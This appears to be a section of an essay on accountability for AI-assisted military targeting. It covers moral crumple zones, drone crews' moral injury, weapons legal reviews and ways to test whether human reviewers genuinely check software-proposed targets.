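The argument depends on the moral premise that when an army kills its enemies, it owes them at least a person who accepts responsibility for their deaths. Their relatives should be able to find out who was responsible and why it happened. If an army can meet this duty only by punishing officers for things they didn't control, using the weapon is unfair either to the dead or to the officers.

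Sparrow thinks human approval of each attack would avoid the problem only for a time, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Human approval also leaves a smaller version of the problem. A pilot who fires at an icon because an AI has marked it as hostile, or an officer who works through a target list, relies on a judgement they didn't make and may be unable to check.

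### Why commanders and states still answer

The usual reply is that people choose to use these weapons and can answer for that choice. The philosopher Michael Robillard concludes in the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, since it already spreads responsibility across the ranks.

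This works for most cases. If a commander sends a weapon into a town knowing that it behaves unpredictably there, the launch is reckless whatever the weapon hits. If thorough testing gave the commander good reason to trust the weapon but it fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, the deaths are an accident. Sparrow accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no more difficulty than other long-range weapons.

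Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon's error rate is known in advance. If tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 500 launches, an army that launches 5,000 of them in a campaign should expect about ten wrongful attacks. The senior person who decided that ten were acceptable should answer for them, since no operator chose any of them.

That person may not be criminally liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't cover a weapon's actions, because a weapon can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly with the unlawful attack and prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that prosecutors may sometimes be unable to prove this against anyone, including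 the commander, the programmers and the people who reviewed the weapon's legality. Each can point to their limited role in the decision and to the complexity of the machine.

Command responsibility suits decision support better than autonomous weapons, because the subordinates are human. If reviewers recklessly approve strikes on civilians without opening the files, and their commander knows this and lets it continue, the commander may be guilty too.

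A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if no court convicts an individual. Researchers writing for the ICRC (2023) add that states have a duty to prevent and suppress such violations. But relatives can receive compensation without learning who was responsible or why the violation happened. According to SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the policy debate has given little attention to how to hold people responsible in practice.

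### The nearest person takes the blame

After a failure, it is probably more likely that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technological system.

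One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later came out that managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and that workers had instructions to cut corners when testing valves.

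The operators' mistakes made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny this. But other people had built and run the plant in a way that made those mistakes likely.

The officer known as B., who says he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, is in a similar position. A prosecutor could easily connect him to particular strikes, although more senior people gave permission to skip reviewing the underlying intelligence. B. bears some blame because he knew how little he was checking. But trying him alone would leave the same arrangement in place for his successor.

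### What an investigator would need

An army therefore needs to know who made the decisions behind a strike and why, including those made before the final approval. Knowing who set the software's threshold and the casualty limit matters most, because those choices can affect thousands of strikes.

Everyone named should write down their reasons before the strike, in their own words. If an officer writes them after a strike has gone wrong, they are a defence, and nobody can tell whether they influenced the decision. A stock phrase like "matched the profile" is also an inadequate answer for a family that wants to know why the bomb hit their house.

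Logs should let an investigator reconstruct what the reviewer saw, including the evidence, the age of each image, the software version and any warnings, as well as how long the file was open. In the Minab case, such logs could establish whether the platform displayed a warning about old intelligence and, if so, who dismissed it. They would also protect a reviewer whose screen left out a crucial fact, because investigators would turn their attention to whoever designed the screen or failed to update the database.

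The unit must not be able to edit the logs, and somebody outside it needs the right to read them. Armies will want to keep the logs secret, with some justification, because an enemy could use them to learn how to avoid detection. Outsiders can probably expect no more than an independent inspector with security clearance. Officers who expect a court to read every entry may also start to write defensively, recording what a lawyer would like to see, which is one reason to compare their explanations with the time they spent on the file.

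### What remote killing does to crews

Responsibility for deaths can harm the people who bear it. One such harm is moral injury, the lasting damage that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Lee points out in *The Distance Paradox* that researchers have no agreed definition of moral injury, and most available figures for drone crews measure post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) instead.

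*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports on 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had seen at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Lee gives a rate of 6.9% for personnel on the ground in Afghanistan, and interviews with British drone crews did not suggest a very different rate among them.

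Comparisons of drone crews' mental health with that of other groups conflict. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) cites a 2023 review that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in the crews of crewed aircraft. But Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, found that the rate of new PTSD diagnoses was 34% lower among 2,856 enlisted drone operators than among other soldiers. The operators were also 35% less likely to be screened, so the Army may have missed some cases. Among soldiers who were screened, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. A study that Congress put in its annual defence bill may provide better figures. It would cover conditions including moral injury and burnout, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological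 study on drone operators, analysts* (2025).

In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) measured moral injury directly in about 370 drone personnel. They don't say how common it was, but it was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible. Those with supportive leaders felt less betrayed. Similarly, in the 2019 survey, the more often people had felt partly responsible for harm to bystanders or had watched enemy forces kill civilians, the more likely they were to meet the PTSD criteria. People who worked 51 hours or more a week were also more likely to meet them.

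Lee's 90 interviews with Britain's Reaper drone community help to explain these results. A crew may watch a man for weeks, see him play with his children, kill him, and then keep filming while his family receives the body. Lee calls this the "re-humanising of targets", a meaning close to the one used in reconciliation work. Two interviewees eventually could no longer kill even a lawful target. One of them, Jake, once had to choose which of two men to strike, and wondered whether he had the right to make that decision.

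### Whether the harm is a reason to remove people

The crews' distress seems to come partly from the concern for bystanders that Wilson hopes will restrain violence, so giving the job to machines to spare the crews could also remove that concern. There is some evidence that it does restrain violence. Campo (2015), in *Distance in War*, interviewed more than 100 American crew members who had killed with drones. Of these, 22 described a mission on which they were told to strike but something "did not feel right". They looked into it and recommended or demanded a different course. All 22 believed that simply following directions would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other unintended damage.

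Nobody checked these accounts, and Campo, an Air Force officer, was defending drone crews against the charge that they treat war as a video game. Even so, up to a fifth of the crew members gave such an account, which is better evidence of human restraint than a few famous surrenders. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the response came after the target was dead.

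On balance, the evidence supports keeping people in the decision if they have the time and authority to stop a strike. An army that relies on their conscience should expect some of them to suffer for it and should pay for their care. Shorter hours can prevent part of this harm, and fewer civilian deaths would help everybody. The same evidence is a strong reason against making people approve strikes they can't examine, because they may feel responsible for the deaths of bystanders they had no real chance of saving.

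This evidence comes mainly from people who watch their targets on video, and it may not apply to staff who review lists. Blair and House, a drone pilot and a crew counsellor whom Lee quotes, argue that a crew's attachment to a target depends on how sharp the picture is and how long they watch. Somebody who reads each name for 20 seconds might feel no distress during a whole war, but that would not be a reason to favour the arrangement.

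### Practising doubt and refusal

An army can teach what Campo's 22 crew members did. They noticed that something seemed wrong, asked for more information, formed their own understanding of the area and proposed an alternative. Reviewers could practise these steps on files that look convincing but contain a flaw.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to oblige states to teach users about the limits of autonomous targeting. Such teaching is necessary but probably not enough. Neil Renic told a 2024 conference in Vienna that operators of such systems lose both the ability and the inclination to question them, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*. Exercises should therefore include pressures that discourage questions, such as an impatient commander, a growing queue and a fluent explanation from the software. Trainees also need to find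 out afterwards whether they were right, which operators seldom learn in a real campaign.

Lee describes squadrons that play videos of strikes at the morning briefing to help crews learn, which adds to the pressure on whoever is flying. Those briefings could also show cases where a crew decided not to strike. Holding fire can be hard on people. One crew member told Lee that the real difficulty comes when civilians are nearby and the crew has to "leave a threat out there", so crews may need as much support after a cancelled strike as after a completed one.

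About 4% of Campo's interviewees disliked killing so strongly that they took steps to avoid it. Half of them, only about two people, told their leaders, who moved them away from missions likely to involve a strike. The other half avoided such missions secretly, evidently because they feared how others would react, so their commanders couldn't plan around their refusal.

Officers who decline a lawful strike need career protection, but that is not enough if the commander can pass the file to other officers until one approves it. The next officer to receive the file should therefore see the refusal and any reasons given for it. People who can no longer take part in any killing need a transfer that preserves their rank and pay.

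These protections have drawbacks. If troops under fire are waiting for help, a refusal could get them killed, so a second officer must be ready to decide at once. And if everyone troubled by the work transfers out, the people left approving strikes will be those who mind it least. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that personnel with the most harmful experiences may already be more likely to leave. If so, surveys of serving crews would also understate the harm.

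### What a legal review leaves out

States can also ask about people before they buy a system. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires them to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from the first study of the weapon until its adoption. Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military target.

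The article doesn't explain how to carry out a review or require a state to publish the result. Neither the United States, which uses Maven, nor Israel, which uses Lavender, is a party to the Protocol, so it does not bind them as treaty law, though the United States reviews weapons under its own rules. It is also debatable whether software that only proposes targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Even for autonomous weapons, SIPRI (2023) says that how to interpret some rules is unclear or disputed, so honest reviewers could reach different conclusions.

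The most important omission for rehumanisation is the operator. The article does not expressly require reviewers to ask who will operate the system, what training they will have, how many files they will get in an hour or whether they may refuse one. A lawyer could approve a targeting system on the assumption that a careful analyst will use it, and the army could then cut the time for each target to 20 seconds without changing the software.

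A state could fix this without amending the treaty, by interpreting "method of warfare" to include working procedures. Its lawyers could approve a system only if reviewers have a minimum time for each target and have passed a test. The approval would lapse after a major software update or a cut in staff, and somebody would have to visit the headquarters to check.

### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

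An inspector will probably ask how many proposals the reviewers reject, because that figure is easy to collect, but it can be very misleading. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 100. Another reviewer, who has heard that inspectors dislike high approval rates, also rejects 100, but at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
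|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong targets rejected | 100 | about 10 |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 | about 90 |
| Sound targets rejected | 0 | about 90 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 0% | about 10% |

A tenth of the list is wrong, so a reviewer who refuses a tenth of it at random rejects about ten wrong targets and approves the other 90 or so. The approved targets are as likely to be wrong as they were before the review. Counting refusals can expose a headquarters that never refuses anything, but it can't show whether the refused targets were wrong.

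Nobody in a real campaign has a list of the 100 wrong targets, but the organisers of an exercise can plant false targets and see which reviewers notice them. Suppose they plant 50 and a reviewer rejects five. The catch rate is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, and because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Even at the top of that range, the reviewer would miss almost four false targets in five. A reviewer who caught 45 would have a catch rate of 90%, with an interval of about 79% to 96%. Fifty planted targets are therefore enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who rejects targets at random, but too few to rank two good reviewers.

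The organisers must also count how many sound targets each person rejects, because someone who rejects every target will catch all 50 false ones. Anyone who rejects false and sound targets at the same rate contributes nothing.

A realistic test takes a lot of time because false targets have to be fairly rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. If one file in ten is false, 50 false targets require 500 files. At 15 minutes each, that is 125 hours, or about three working weeks for one person. Ten reviewers could share the files and finish in 12.5 hours each, which would give a useful figure for the team, but each person would see only five false targets. Somebody who missed all five could still have a true catch rate as high as 43%, so one such result should not be grounds for dismissal.

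The planted files should copy real mistakes, such as a borrowed phone, a shared name or a naval building that has become a school. People outside the unit should write them, and reviewers should work at their normal pace, including at night. The files must be used only in exercises, because a false target in a live queue could lead to a real strike. Airports can safely project pictures of guns onto scans of real bags because missing a fake gun hurts nobody.

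This test measures only whether reviewers catch factual mistakes. It doesn't count cases where an officer recognises a lawful target and decides to let the man live, so the army still needs to record those refusals separately.

### Signs that human involvement is only formal

An inspector with access to the logs, the staff and the exercise results should be suspicious if:

- nobody can name the person who set the software's threshold or the casualty limit
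- reviewers close files faster than anyone could read them
- the recorded reasons repeat the software's wording, or are the same for every target
- reviewers reject planted false targets no more often than sound ones
- refused targets go to other officers, who approve them without seeing the refusal
- nobody has declined a lawful strike in a year, or those who did have since lost their posts
- inquiries into wrongful strikes end with the last person who clicked.
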